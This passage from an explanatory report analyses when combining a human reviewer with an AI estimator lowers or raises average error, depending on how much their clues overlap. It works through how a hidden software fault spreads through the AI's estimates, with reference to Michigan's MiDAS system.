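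The range in which the combination is best depends on the overlap. When the person has fewer than half of the AI's clues, even a weak AI helps them, but a strong enough AI does better alone. With the values of p and h used here, the combination is never best when the overlap exceeds three-quarters.

A person who allowed for the overlap perfectly would never do worse than the AI alone, so automation does better in this model only because people misuse the advice. Training or a better display could therefore move the threshold. In the last row of the table, though, either would help very little, because the person knows hardly anything that the AI doesn't. A perfect reviewer there would have an average error of about 0.415, compared with the AI's 0.417.

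The model fits Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that adding a person tends to lower accuracy when the AI alone is better than the person. But Amin and colleagues did not test the model on data, and other explanations would fit as well. Someone who defers too much or ignores good advice makes different mistakes from someone who counts evidence twice. The overlap is also hard to measure in a real workplace, and it could change if the AI gained a new source of information, such as a sensor.

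The automation threshold concerns average error, and the model doesn't include faults, but one is easy to add. Suppose a software error raises every estimate from the AI in the last row, which has a precision of 1.4, by 10 units without anyone noticing. Acting alone, the AI bases about 58% of its decision on its clues and the rest on what everyone knew beforehand, so its decisions move by 5.8 units. The person gives the AI's estimate a weight of about 41%, so the person's decisions move by 4.1 units. On the model's squared scale, that halves the extra harm. Like the reviewer in the 10,000-case example, the person limits the damage when the AI fails, here without detecting the fault.

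The result reverses if the fault is in evidence that both the person and the AI use. If the fault also raises the person's own estimate by 10 units, the combined decision moves by 7.1 units, further than the AI's decision would have moved alone. Michigan's examiners were in a similar position when they used the same averaged wages as MiDAS to decide cases.
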